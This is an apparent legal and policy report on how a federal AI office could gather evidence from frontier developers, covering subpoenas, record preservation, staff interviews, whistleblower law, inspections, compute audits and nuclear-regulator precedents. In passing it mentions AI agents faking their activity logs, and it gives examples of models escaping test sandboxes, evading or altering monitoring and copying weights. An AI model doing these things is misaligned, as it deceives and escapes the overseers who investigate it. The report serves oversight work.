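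*United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, set four conditions for enforcing an agency subpoena. The investigation must have a legitimate purpose, the records must be relevant to it, the agency must not already have them, and it must have followed its own procedures. A company can defeat a subpoena by showing that the agency issued it to harass the company or pressure it in another dispute. Because of the third condition, the administrator's staff should search the reports they already hold before demanding more.

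In *McLane v. EEOC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to enforce an EEOC subpoena only for an abuse of discretion. A warehouse worker had lost her job after failing a strength test on her return from maternity leave. The federal employment agency wanted the names and contact details of others who had taken the test, and the trial judge refused to order the company to provide them. In practice, a trial judge who may never have seen an AI evaluation log will probably make the final decision on whether it is relevant. The investigator's sworn statement therefore has to explain in plain words why, for example, an abandoned test run bears on the truth of a published score.

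These tests favor the government, and courts don't often refuse to enforce. They all assume that Congress granted the power in the first place.

### Why a duty to receive reports is not enough

The July U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report and risk summary that a developer submits, but this duty probably does not imply a right to see the evidence behind them. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, bars agencies from making or enforcing investigative demands "except as authorized by law". The bill also lists particular documents that the Under Secretary can request, and a court would probably infer that Congress left out other documents on purpose.

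Other AI bills make the omission look more deliberate. The TRAIN Act would create an administrative subpoena process to help copyright owners, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), and a larger package from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a section on subpoenas for AI model records. A developer's lawyer could fairly ask why Congress would spell out a subpoena power to help copyright owners but only imply one for catastrophic risk.

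The TRAIN Act also has a remedy worth borrowing for a safety statute. If a developer ignores the subpoena, courts presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. Under a similar safety rule, if a developer withheld its login records, courts would presume that staff had started using the model before the review unless the developer proved otherwise. Refusing would then have legal consequences even if no judge held the company in contempt.

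The missing power would fit in a short clause:

> To determine whether any person is subject to this Act or has complied with it, the Under Secretary may subpoena any person to produce records, answer written questions or testify under oath, and may order any person to preserve records for up to one year. If a person refuses, a United States district court may order compliance and punish disobedience as contempt.

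### Federal powers that already exist

The FTC already has two powers, both under permanent law, that it could use to obtain some of this evidence. The first, a civil investigative demand, is in effect a subpoena that can also require written answers. The FTC uses it to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company has at most 20 days to petition against it. If the invented developer advertised its 2% safeguard failure rate to customers and the figure was false, the FTC could demand the test records. Its authority is less clear for a statement that the developer made only to a government office, such as a confidential report on internal use, because no consumer would have relied on it.

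Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. An order to ten or more companies needs clearance from the White House budget office, but the FTC could stay under that number because there are so few frontier developers. The fine for not answering is a few hundred dollars a day. If a company chose to pay it rather than answer, the FTC would have to go to court to get an answer.

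The disclosure administrator could use neither power directly. It would have to persuade the FTC to open an investigation and then share the results. By law, the FTC can share them mainly with other law-enforcement agencies, and an office that only receives reports may not count as one. A bill could avoid this problem by putting the FTC in charge of the disclosures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the FTC, which already has compulsory process, set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms.

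Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness for war, looks broader. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In September 2024 the Commerce Department used it to propose a rule for companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or ran very large computing clusters. The companies would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about training plans, security and the results of safety tests. The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The department had not finalized the rule by then, and it never took effect.

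It is less certain whether section 705 is still in force. When Congress renewed the Act in 2018, it set most of it, including this section, to expire on September 30, 2025, so an official who wanted to use it now would first have to confirm that a later extension is in effect. Section 705 also provides that the power lasts for two years after the Act lapses, which would carry it into 2027 without an extension, though a company could reply that an expired law leaves little to administer. Even if the power is in force, it covers only information needed to administer the Act, which is about national defense. A score on a biological-weapons test fits that purpose fairly well, but the minutes of an internal review fit it badly.

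Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more of them once Democrats take control in January. Committees can make embarrassing facts public, as they may soon do with the chipmaker Nvidia. But they choose their subjects by political interest, so they are unlikely to check quarterly safety reports year after year.

### A sample demand

The following demand covers claims 4 and 5. It assumes that the fictional developer released "Model X" in April, then told the administrator that a March review came before any internal use and that no critical safety incident occurred in the first quarter.

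> Produce these records for Model X, including every saved version and every internal code name, and keep the original timestamps and edit histories. The period is January 1 to March 31 unless an item gives other dates. (1) Provide an index of every test for catastrophic risk that began in the period, including runs that staff stopped, repeated or left out of the report, and the complete log of each run that the Under Secretary selects from the index. (2) For the decision on internal use, provide the review, its drafts, and every approval or objection; documents sufficient to show who made the decision, when, and what they had read; and access logs sufficient to show the first use of each version by anyone outside the team that trained it. (3) Provide every ticket, alert and follow-up report about a model reaching a system outside its test environment, evading or altering monitoring, or copying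 weights, and about any outsider's access to weights, at whatever severity staff rated it, with any change of rating. (4) Provide messages from March 1 to April 15, on any account or app used for work, to or from the seven people in Schedule A, that mention Model X and any term in Schedule B. (5) Provide every draft of the transparency report and of the quarterly incident statement, with comments. (6) Provide the automatic-deletion settings of each system that holds these records, and any change to them since January 1. (7) For each document withheld on legal grounds, list its date, author, recipients and subject.

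The phrase "sufficient to show" lets the company produce only the earliest few login records, if those are enough, instead of thousands. Comparing the drafts in item 5 is one of the few ways to find an omission. If the second draft mentioned "one containment failure" and the fourth did not, an investigator would know to ask about that failure.

Item 3 describes events in ordinary words because a demand for "all reports of critical safety incidents" would be too narrow. A developer that had classified every escape as minor could truthfully answer that it had no such reports. A demand that uses only the model's release name can also be too narrow. If engineers called the model "Heron" until the week of its release, a search for "Model X" would miss documents from most of the quarter.

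A demand can also fail by being too broad. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees who each send 100 messages a working day. A demand for "all messages about safety" between March 1 and April 15 would mean searching about 16.5 million messages, and reviewing them all at a minute each would take 275,000 hours. The company would have a good case that the burden was unreasonable, and the judge might narrow the demand in ways that lost the important parts. Even if the company didn't object, it could deliver millions of pages that a small office had no time to read. The seven people in item 4 would have sent about 23,000 messages, which would take about 385 hours to read even before search terms reduced the number.

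Choosing seven people is risky because the important message may be on an eighth person's account. It is usually best to demand organization charts and the index of tests first, then choose the names.

Investigators should send some of their demands to other companies, such as the developer's cloud provider. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so an investigator who relied only on the developer's logs could be misled even if the developer was hiding nothing. The cloud provider's network records would show whether a machine had connected to the outside world, and neither the developer nor its model could normally edit them.

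### Keeping the records in existence

A subpoena for deleted messages produces nothing. Many companies delete chats automatically after a fixed period, which is lawful until the company has a duty to keep them. If staff messages are deleted after 90 days, the March messages about the review would be gone by the end of June, so an employee's tip in July would come too late to preserve them.

The retention rules in the July bill cover reports more than evidence. A large developer must keep the full audit report while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward, and must keep for five years anything it redacts from a publication. No one has to keep test logs, tickets or messages that no auditor or verifier looked at. The bill sets no penalty for discarding a verifier's supporting materials, probably because of a mistake in subsection lettering. The penalty clause in the June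 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did list the recordkeeping subsection.

A good statute would name the raw records to be kept and set a retention period for each. Five years is reasonable for test results, approvals and incident tickets. Full logs of every model run could be too large to keep that long, so one or two years might be enough for them, with five years for the index.

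A preservation order, issued before a subpoena, requires a company to stop deleting certain records immediately while lawyers argue over who may see them. The order places little burden on the company and reveals none of its records, so an agency can reasonably issue one on thin evidence. Without a statute behind it, a letter asking a company to preserve records is mostly a warning, but it is still useful because a company that deletes records after receiving it will struggle to claim the deletion was routine.

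Chat is usually the weak point in preserving documents. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats during an antitrust case, because it let each employee decide whether to turn off a setting that deleted messages after 24 hours. An order should therefore name the chat systems it covers and require the company to turn off automatic deletion centrally.

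Developers are already preparing for such demands. WilmerHale's November alert, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised them to review their document-retention and response protocols before inquiries begin in the new Congress. That review can lead a company to keep more documents, but the company can also legally decide to keep fewer, which is another reason to put retention periods in the statute.

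### Questioning staff

What people write down can differ a good deal from what happened. Suppose the invented developer hands over a review marked "approved" on March 4 and a log showing the first internal login on March 5. These documents support claim 4, but when questioned, the reviewer might explain that managers had announced the launch on March 2 and gave her twenty minutes to sign. Documents can also make a company look worse than it is, as when a ticket titled "sandbox escape, severity 1" records a drill.

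Interviews without documents mislead at least as easily. A head of safety may sincerely say that models are always reviewed before use, without knowing that engineers had been using an earlier version of the model since February. People also forget dates and repeat the version of events that their team has settled on. Without the access log, an investigator would not know to ask about the February logins and would accept the answer.

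Informal interviews are quick and need no special power, since the employee talks voluntarily. The employee is not under oath. These interviews suit background questions, such as how the ticket system works or what a code name means. Sworn testimony needs a subpoena or the witness's agreement, and it produces a transcript that the government can use in court. It also makes people careful, so it is poorly suited to exploratory questions but useful for getting on record an account that the investigator already mostly understands.

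For claim 4, the investigator could sensibly start with the staff who run the access system, who can explain what the timestamps mean and have little reason to distort the answer. The investigator would then interview the reviewers separately, if possible on the same day, so that they cannot compare answers. Next would be anyone who objected or has since left, then the manager who approved internal use, and finally the executive who signed the disclosure. By then the investigator should know most of the answers, but the executive's lawyers will have heard about the early interviews. If there is a real risk that witnesses will coordinate their stories, it may be better to question the executive early and again at the end.

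In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction because the witness's answer, although misleading, was literally true. An executive asked whether any model got out of its sandbox might similarly reply, "We had no critical safety incident last quarter," which could be true even if three models got out. The questioner has to notice that the executive answered a different question, and ask again.

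### Company lawyers and legal privilege

Anyone compelled to appear before a federal agency has a right to bring a lawyer. The company usually offers its own for free, and most employees accept. That lawyer's duty is to the company, which will normally learn what the employee said. An engineer who thinks the review was a sham may not want to say so in front of the company's lawyer. Agencies have limited means of preventing this. In *SEC v. Csapo* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not exclude a witness's chosen lawyer just because the lawyer also represented other witnesses. The SEC needed concrete evidence that the lawyer would obstruct the investigation. A statute could require officials to tell every witness, in private, that they may choose a different lawyer, and could make the company pay for one.

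Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended it to conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a developer can withhold an engineer's memo to the legal department about a model's escape, but the engineer still has to answer when an investigator asks what the model did.

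Companies sometimes put lawyers in charge of an investigation partly to make the results privileged, and developers may do the same with safety reviews. Courts sometimes reject the claim of privilege. After Capital One's data breach in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a technical report on the cause, and a court ordered the bank to give it to the people suing because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The same reasoning should apply to a review that a developer's own framework requires. Congress could remove the doubt by providing that no review, test or incident report required by the Act or by a published framework is privileged. Developers may also object that a document contains trade secrets, but that is usually a reason to restrict who sees it rather than to withhold it.

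Individuals may also refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate them. Companies have no such right, so investigators can obtain company records even when the people who wrote them stay silent.

### Lying and destroying records

General criminal law already covers much of the lying and document destruction that could obstruct the administrator's work, and would apply without any new provision. Knowingly and willfully lying to a federal official about a material fact in an official matter carries up to five years in prison, even in an informal conversation with no oath. The Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that a false "no" is enough. Lying under oath is perjury, which also carries up to five years. Destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the person only expects an investigation and it has not yet begun.

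These laws punish only deliberate acts, and violations are hard to prove. They don't apply when a chat system deletes messages on schedule or an engineer misremembers a date. The threat of punishment works best on individuals, who may be less willing than their employer to take a risk over a quarterly report.

### Protection for employees who speak

Employees are often the first to know that a disclosure is false, and an administrator who hears from one can write a far better subpoena. But developers have had strong means of keeping employees quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They point out that federal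 protection for private-sector workers is generally tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts. An employee who warns that a model might break out of its test environment may not be reporting anything illegal, and so may lack protection.

The SEC's rule on silencing agreements, Rule 21F-17, is the simplest model. Nobody may impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, whether by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or by threatening to. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC had found no instance of the statement stopping anyone, but the wording alone was enough to violate the rule. The agency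 therefore did not have to find an employee who had been silenced, which is difficult. The rule also lets SEC staff talk to an employee who has contacted them without asking the company's lawyer first.

Employees of nuclear plant operators and their contractors can complain to the Labor Department if they suffer retaliation for raising a safety concern. The department can order reinstatement and back pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine the operator, even if the employee settles the complaint.

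SB 53 protects staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. However, it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who saw a model's traffic leave the building would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

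Section 113 of the June draft covered a much wider group of people. Any employee or contractor, past or present, could report to a regulator, the police, Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation could go to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, to a jury. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration. Under a burden of proof taken from aviation law, the employee had to show only that the report contributed to the firing, and the employer then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. That matters because hardly anyone can prove that a firing was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues note of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January.

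The U.S. House of Representatives draft was weaker on what people could report. It defined an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, which would leave out many warnings about dangerous but lawful conduct. The draft may still cover such warnings because it also protected disclosures "under" the civil-service whistleblower statute, which covers any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But an employer would argue that this statute is only for government employees and adds nothing for anyone else. Sen. Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act avoids this dispute by using the danger standard directly. In June, Grassley and Sen. Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

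| Protection | Who is covered | What they may report | What happens to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | SEC penalties, even if nobody was silenced |
| Nuclear whistleblower law | Employees of operators and contractors | Safety concerns and violations | Reinstatement and back pay; separate fines from the nuclear regulator |
| SB 53 | Employees who manage critical-incident risk | Violations of SB 53; danger from catastrophic risk | Lawsuit by the employee |
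| June draft, section 113 | Employees and contractors, past and present | Violations of federal AI law, and possibly other dangers | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Grassley bill | Employees; the defense-bill version adds contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers | Remedies for retaliation; no forced arbitration |
| July FRONTIER Act | Nobody | – | – |

The sponsors had presented whistleblower protection as part of the bargain over state law. A document from Rep. Trahan's office, quoted by ArcaMax, listed it among the standards that "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". Seven weeks later, the July bill kept the preemption but left out the protection. Employees could still report incidents through the bill's public channel. However, the Under Secretary must review each report from a developer but only "may" review one from anybody else, so an employee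 could risk their career on a report that no official has to read. The channel also covers only incidents, so it would not suit someone who knew that the company had doctored a test score.

SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive the July bill's preemption clause, because it regulates how developers treat their staff, not what they disclose. But the half that protects employees who report violations of SB 53 would lose most of its use, because few violations would be left to report once federal law had displaced California's disclosure rules. Restoring section 113 would solve that problem, since a false transparency report would then breach federal law. Congress should also add the danger standard from the Grassley bill and let the administrator fine companies over silencing agreements, as the SEC does.

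## Entering a developer's premises

Officials who enter a company's premises can search for themselves, whereas under a subpoena the company does the searching. The July FRONTIER Act gives officials no right to enter. If Congress added one, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches would limit how officials used it.

### When officials need a warrant

American cities inspected buildings for fire and health hazards without warrants for more than a century. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court required a warrant to inspect a home if the occupant objects. *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) extended the rule to businesses on the same day. A warehouse owner had refused to let Seattle's fire department in for a routine check and had received a suspended $100 fine. The justices reversed the conviction. Because a company can challenge a subpoena before being penalized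 for refusing it, they saw no reason to give it less protection against an official who comes to inspect in person.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let inspectors enter any workplace "without delay" and did not mention warrants. In September 1975, an inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, that had come up in the agency's selection process. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow. If an AI statute said only that officials "may enter", a developer could probably turn them away if they had no warrant. Without a warrant or consent, they could enter only the areas open to the public, such as the lobby at most AI companies.

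The government had argued that the delay would let employers hide hazards. The Court answered that most businesses consent to inspection, and that inspectors can obtain a warrant *ex parte* (without telling the company) and come back unannounced.

### Industries exempt from the warrant rule

Officials may inspect businesses in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant because anyone who goes into the industry knows the government supervises it heavily. The exemption began with liquor dealers, in *Colonnade v. United States* (1970), and gun dealers, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to mines and quarries, although quarries had no long history of regulation. It held that the most important factor was how pervasive and regular the regulation was.

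In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court added automobile junkyards to the industries that the government may inspect without a warrant. Police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard, found that the owner had neither a license nor the required record of vehicles, and traced several cars and parts to thefts. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Inspecting without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect regular inspections for stated purposes and by limiting when, where and what officials may search.

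In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the exemption for closely regulated industries narrowly. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused could be jailed for six months. The Court struck it down 5–4 because operators had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and it refused to add hotels because they are not "intrinsically dangerous". Little writes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, an analysis on the legal site SCOTUSblog, that the ruling appears to restrict the exemption.

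### Whether frontier AI would be exempt

The best argument for exempting AI inspections from the warrant rule is the danger the models pose. In *Dewey*, the Court said it would be absurd if officials could never inspect a new industry without a warrant just because its regulation was recent, and gave nuclear power as an example. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is arguably more dangerous than a junkyard. Under the July U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer could not operate a frontier model without registering every year and paying a fee, so it would have reason to expect government oversight. Lower courts have also applied the exemption beyond the four industries. Several federal appeals courts treat food and drug inspections like those of gun dealers, according to Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks.

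A developer would reply that its industry has almost no history of federal oversight. In *Patel*, the Court gave no weight to hotel licenses because every business in Los Angeles needs a license, and the bill's registration form, which lists names and addresses, is not much more than that. Most of the bill's other duties concern what developers publish, whereas mining law regulates the work itself. The Court also warned that if general business rules were enough, hardly any company would fall outside the exemption, citing a brief that Google, now a frontier developer, had filed on the hotels' side.

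Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the government would still have to meet the three conditions in *Burger*. Its interest in preventing catastrophes is substantial, but it would find it harder to show that warrantless inspections are necessary. Staff can change a permission or switch on a neglected monitoring tool in minutes, so inspections should be unannounced, but an *ex parte* warrant allows that too. Getting warrants would also be less of a burden than in *Burger*, where police were inspecting five to ten businesses a day. If there were eight large developers and officials visited each twice a year, they would need only 16 warrants a year. Congress could meet the last condition by fixing the number of visits in the statute and listing the systems that officials may examine.

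A court would probably require a warrant under the July bill. The argument for an exemption from the warrant requirement would be stronger under the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A company that accepts a federal license also accepts some supervision. The Court in *See* also declined to question programs that require an inspection before a company markets a product. A law with an approval process could therefore make the inspection part of the application.

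### What a careful statute would say

An administrative warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. Under *Barlow's*, officials don't need evidence that the company broke the law if they can show that they chose it under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often the agency inspects businesses of that type. A Justice Department brief describes a later case in which a court upheld a warrant to inspect Mosher Steel because the workplace-safety agency had selected the company at random under such a plan.

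With so few companies, the plan might promise each developer one visit every six months, in a randomly chosen week. It should also leave some chance of a second visit in that period, because otherwise a developer visited in January would know it was safe until July. A reported incident or an employee's tip could justify an extra visit, since specific evidence of a violation is the other ground for a warrant.

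It would be unwise for Congress to rely on the exemption when warrants are this cheap. A statute could say:

> The Under Secretary may enter, at reasonable times, any place where a person trains, stores or operates a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or keeps records of doing so. Officials may examine and copy records and system settings, and may question staff in private. The person shall provide the accounts, credentials and technical help that the inspection requires. A federal magistrate judge may issue a warrant, without notice to the person, on specific evidence of a violation or on proof that the Under Secretary selected the person under a plan with neutral criteria. No penalty for refusing entry applies until a judge has heard the person's objections. Officials may require the person to preserve records in the meantime.

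Like the subpoena power, this power has to cover companies that say they are below the threshold, so the clause uses the lower figure of 10^25. It also includes a duty to help, because inspectors need someone at the company to give them an account and tell them which of 40 databases holds the training records.

Expressly mentioning records avoids a gap in the workplace-safety law, whose entry clause listed machines and materials but not documents. In *Barlow's*, the Labor Department argued that its inspectors could still read a broad range of company files without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and said that care over the scope of a search is particularly important with documents. Almost everything at an AI developer is a document of some kind, so the warrant application should name the systems to be searched, such as the training scheduler, the access-control system,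 the evaluation database and the queue of safety alerts.

### What officials can learn on site

Since most of the evidence is digital, the main advantage of being on site is that officials can query the developer's systems and immediately follow up on the results. Suppose an inspector asks for every training job in the past six months that used more than 1,000 chips. One of the 14 entries on the list, "heron-rl-3", matches nothing in the developer's disclosures. Two minutes later the inspector can see who started it and which model it modified. Getting each of those answers by subpoena could take weeks, and the developer would have time to think about how to respond.

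The inspector can also see on the screen how the query filters records. A company that hands over a printout of "all safety alerts for March" may have left out those that staff closed as duplicates, perhaps innocently, and the printout would not show the omission. But a live query shows only what the database holds that day, so it won't reveal a record that somebody deleted last month unless the system also logs deletions.

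Access to the model weights is probably the best subject for an unannounced visit. A framework might state that 40 people can copy the weights. The access-control system could show that 40 people have permission by name, another 200 inherit it through a group, and a whole team shares the password to an automated account with the same permission. A document demand might produce only the official list of 40. The excess access would show that the company had not followed its framework and would make it harder to trust a statement that no theft occurred, though it would not prove that anyone stole the weights.

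Officials can also compare a written procedure with what people do. If the framework requires two people to approve a model for internal use, officials can ask staff to open the approval tool and show how the last five approvals happened. They may find that one manager holds both approval rights, or that the second approval always arrives within ten seconds of the first. For claim 5, they could watch the team on duty handle the next few alerts. People are more careful when officials are watching, and a three-day visit covers very little of a quarter. The nuclear regulator reduces this problem by keeping resident inspectors at the plants it regulates.

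Inspectors learn some of the most useful information by accident. An engineer helping with a query may mention that nobody has used a particular dashboard since February, which no one would think to include in a reply to a subpoena. The company will want a lawyer or an escort in the room. An AI statute should give inspectors the right to question employees privately, as the workplace-safety law does.

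### How to conduct the visit

Advance notice makes sense when officials need particular people or a lot of preparation. For a check of training computation, a week's notice lets the company find the engineers who ran the job and set up the accounts. The company would struggle to rewrite months of records in that time if a cloud provider holds a second set. Notice defeats the purpose when officials want to see permissions, alert queues or monitoring settings as they normally are, and even a wait in the lobby may be too long. The statute could require developers to keep a read-only account ready so that inspectors can look within minutes. Inspectors should also ask for a list of every permission changed after they arrived.

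The office is usually a better place to inspect than the data center, because employees work there and can reach nearly all the records from their desks. An inspector in a data center cannot tell what the machines have been computing by looking at them. But counting the chips gives an upper limit on how much the developer could have computed there, and following the cables can show whether a supposedly isolated test system is connected to the internet. The July bill's registration form asks for the addresses of offices but not data centers, so it would not help officials find them.

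Officials might prefer to use their own laptops, with software they trust, but connecting an outside laptop to a network that holds model weights is a security risk, and a developer would be right to object. If officials use the company's terminals instead, the company controls what appears on the screen and can log every query, and so learn what they suspect. A reasonable compromise is for officials to pick a company terminal themselves, run the queries there, and analyze the exported records in a separate room on their own machine, which stays off the network.

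Copies are better evidence than notes, especially if the case reaches court. They also create a risk of leaks, because the government would hold files that competitors and foreign spies want. Under the July bill, a developer could require even its own auditors to read materials on its premises, and could restrict their copying and note-taking, to protect trade secrets or security. An auditor under those restrictions might find a wrong timestamp but have no record of it to use as evidence.

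Whether officials should take a copy depends on the record. They should copy access logs, approvals, job lists and incident tickets, which are strong evidence and would be of limited use to a thief. They can read weapons-test questions and training code on site, but could take away only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. If a dispute arose later, a court could order the company to produce the file and check whether it still matched the fingerprint.

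Cloud providers are a good second source because they measure their customers' use to bill for it. Officials can normally get those records by subpoena, without entering the provider's buildings. Some providers are also major investors in the developers they serve, so their records are not completely independent. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centers, so there is no outside provider to ask. Officials would have to rely on chip production records and electricity bills, which give a rougher estimate.

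### Checking the training computation

Suppose the invented developer supports claim 1 by stating that it trained the model on 20,000 chips for 130 days, that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and that the run averaged 40% of that maximum. The total is 20,000 × 130 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14, or about 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold.

The run should have used 20,000 × 130 × 24 = 62.4 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The provider's invoices for the period show 88 million. If all of that had gone into the model at 40% of peak speed, the total would be 1.27 × 10^26. This doesn't prove the claim false, because developers also use chips to serve customers, train other models and run experiments, and some sit idle. But the developer now has 25.6 million chip-hours to explain. The provider may not know what its customer ran on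 them, so the officials look at the developer's job scheduler:

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Share of peak speed | Operations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 62.4 million | 40% | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 15 million | 30% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Other models, customers and idle time | 10.6 million | – | 0 |
| Total | 88 million | – | 1.06 × 10^26 |

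On these figures, the model is over the threshold and claim 1 is false. The result depends heavily on utilization, the share of peak speed achieved. At 45% utilization instead of 40%, the main run alone would have crossed the threshold. Reinforcement learning usually has lower utilization, and if it were below about 19% here, the total would stay under 10^26.

Utilization is also easy to misread. A provider's monitoring may report chips as "90% utilized", but that usually means they were busy 90% of the time, not that they performed 90% of the operations they could have. An inspector who put 90% into the formula would get 2.0 × 10^26 for the main run and wrongly accuse the developer of using more than twice as much computing power as it did.

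The training log offers a better check. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model has 500 billion weights and the log shows it processing 2.67 million tokens a second, the run performed about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. That is 40% of the maximum for 20,000 chips, which matches the developer's figure. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, the calculation should count only the weights used.

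The developer might still dispute the 1.6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeeded. If only the operations used to adjust the weights counted, and they made up a third of the 1.6 × 10^25, the total would fall to about 9.5 × 10^25. The July bill counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes producing the attempts, but the Under Secretary should settle the point by regulation before a case depends on it.

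A developer could hide the reinforcement learning by running it with a second provider and showing officials only the first provider's invoices. The officials should also search the company's payment records for payments to any other supplier of computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, the missing 15 million chip-hours would have cost $30 million, which is difficult to hide in a company's accounts.

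## How nuclear, bank and securities regulators inspect, and where they failed

Federal regulators of nuclear plants, banks and securities firms already have the powers over documents, staff and premises that the July FRONTIER Act would withhold from the Under Secretary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors, the Federal Reserve and other agencies supervise banks, and the SEC examines brokers and investment advisers. Each has missed or mishandled a disaster despite having all the legal power it needed. Congress could copy these powers fairly easily, but the failures had more to do with what inspectors knew, whom they asked, and what happened after they found a problem.

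### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.50.70 Inspections* requires the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed security and radiation rules. Employees may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The operator also provides the inspectors' office space.

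When the NRC proposed stationing inspectors at plants, a commenter objected that this was a warrantless search of the kind the Supreme Court had rejected in *Barlow's*. The NRC replied that all its licensees had consented to inspection in advance. An AI office could not make that argument today, because developers need no federal license.

The access rule would do little at an AI developer if copied word for word. A badge lets a plant employee walk up to the pumps, but most of a developer's employees cannot open the model weights, and many cannot see other teams' logs. A statute would have to specify which employees the inspector's access should match. The security staff who investigate leaks are probably the best choice, since they can usually read logs from across the company. The ban on announcing an inspector would also need a digital version that lets only a few named people see that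 an inspector has logged in or what they searched for.

Operators also have a duty of accuracy that is stricter than anything in the AI bills. NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* requires that the information a licensee gives the Commission, and the records it must keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule doesn't contain the word "knowingly", so a careless error can violate it, and "complete" covers omissions. Under a similar rule, the invented developer could not report a low score on its biological-weapons test and omit an earlier, higher one.

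The same section imposes a weaker duty to volunteer information. A licensee must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety. But the licensee violates this duty only if it has identified the information as significant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*. Under the same rule, an AI developer that never looked closely at its safety alerts would have nothing to report.

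The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.72.82 Inspections and tests* also requires licensees that store spent fuel to perform any tests the NRC considers necessary, or to let the NRC perform them. This is a precedent for giving an AI regulator both inspection and testing authority.

Resident inspectors routinely walk through the plant, watch operators at work and read the plant's own list of problems, while specialists from regional offices visit for larger inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the standard inspection program took 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. Operators also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC uses with its own findings to decide which plants need more attention.

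### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in northwestern Ohio, an 80-ton steel lid called the vessel head closes the top of the reactor. For several years, water containing boric acid leaked from cracks in some of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the head, and ate into the steel. In early March 2002, workers found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. They came across it by chance while repairing a cracked nozzle, and it went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

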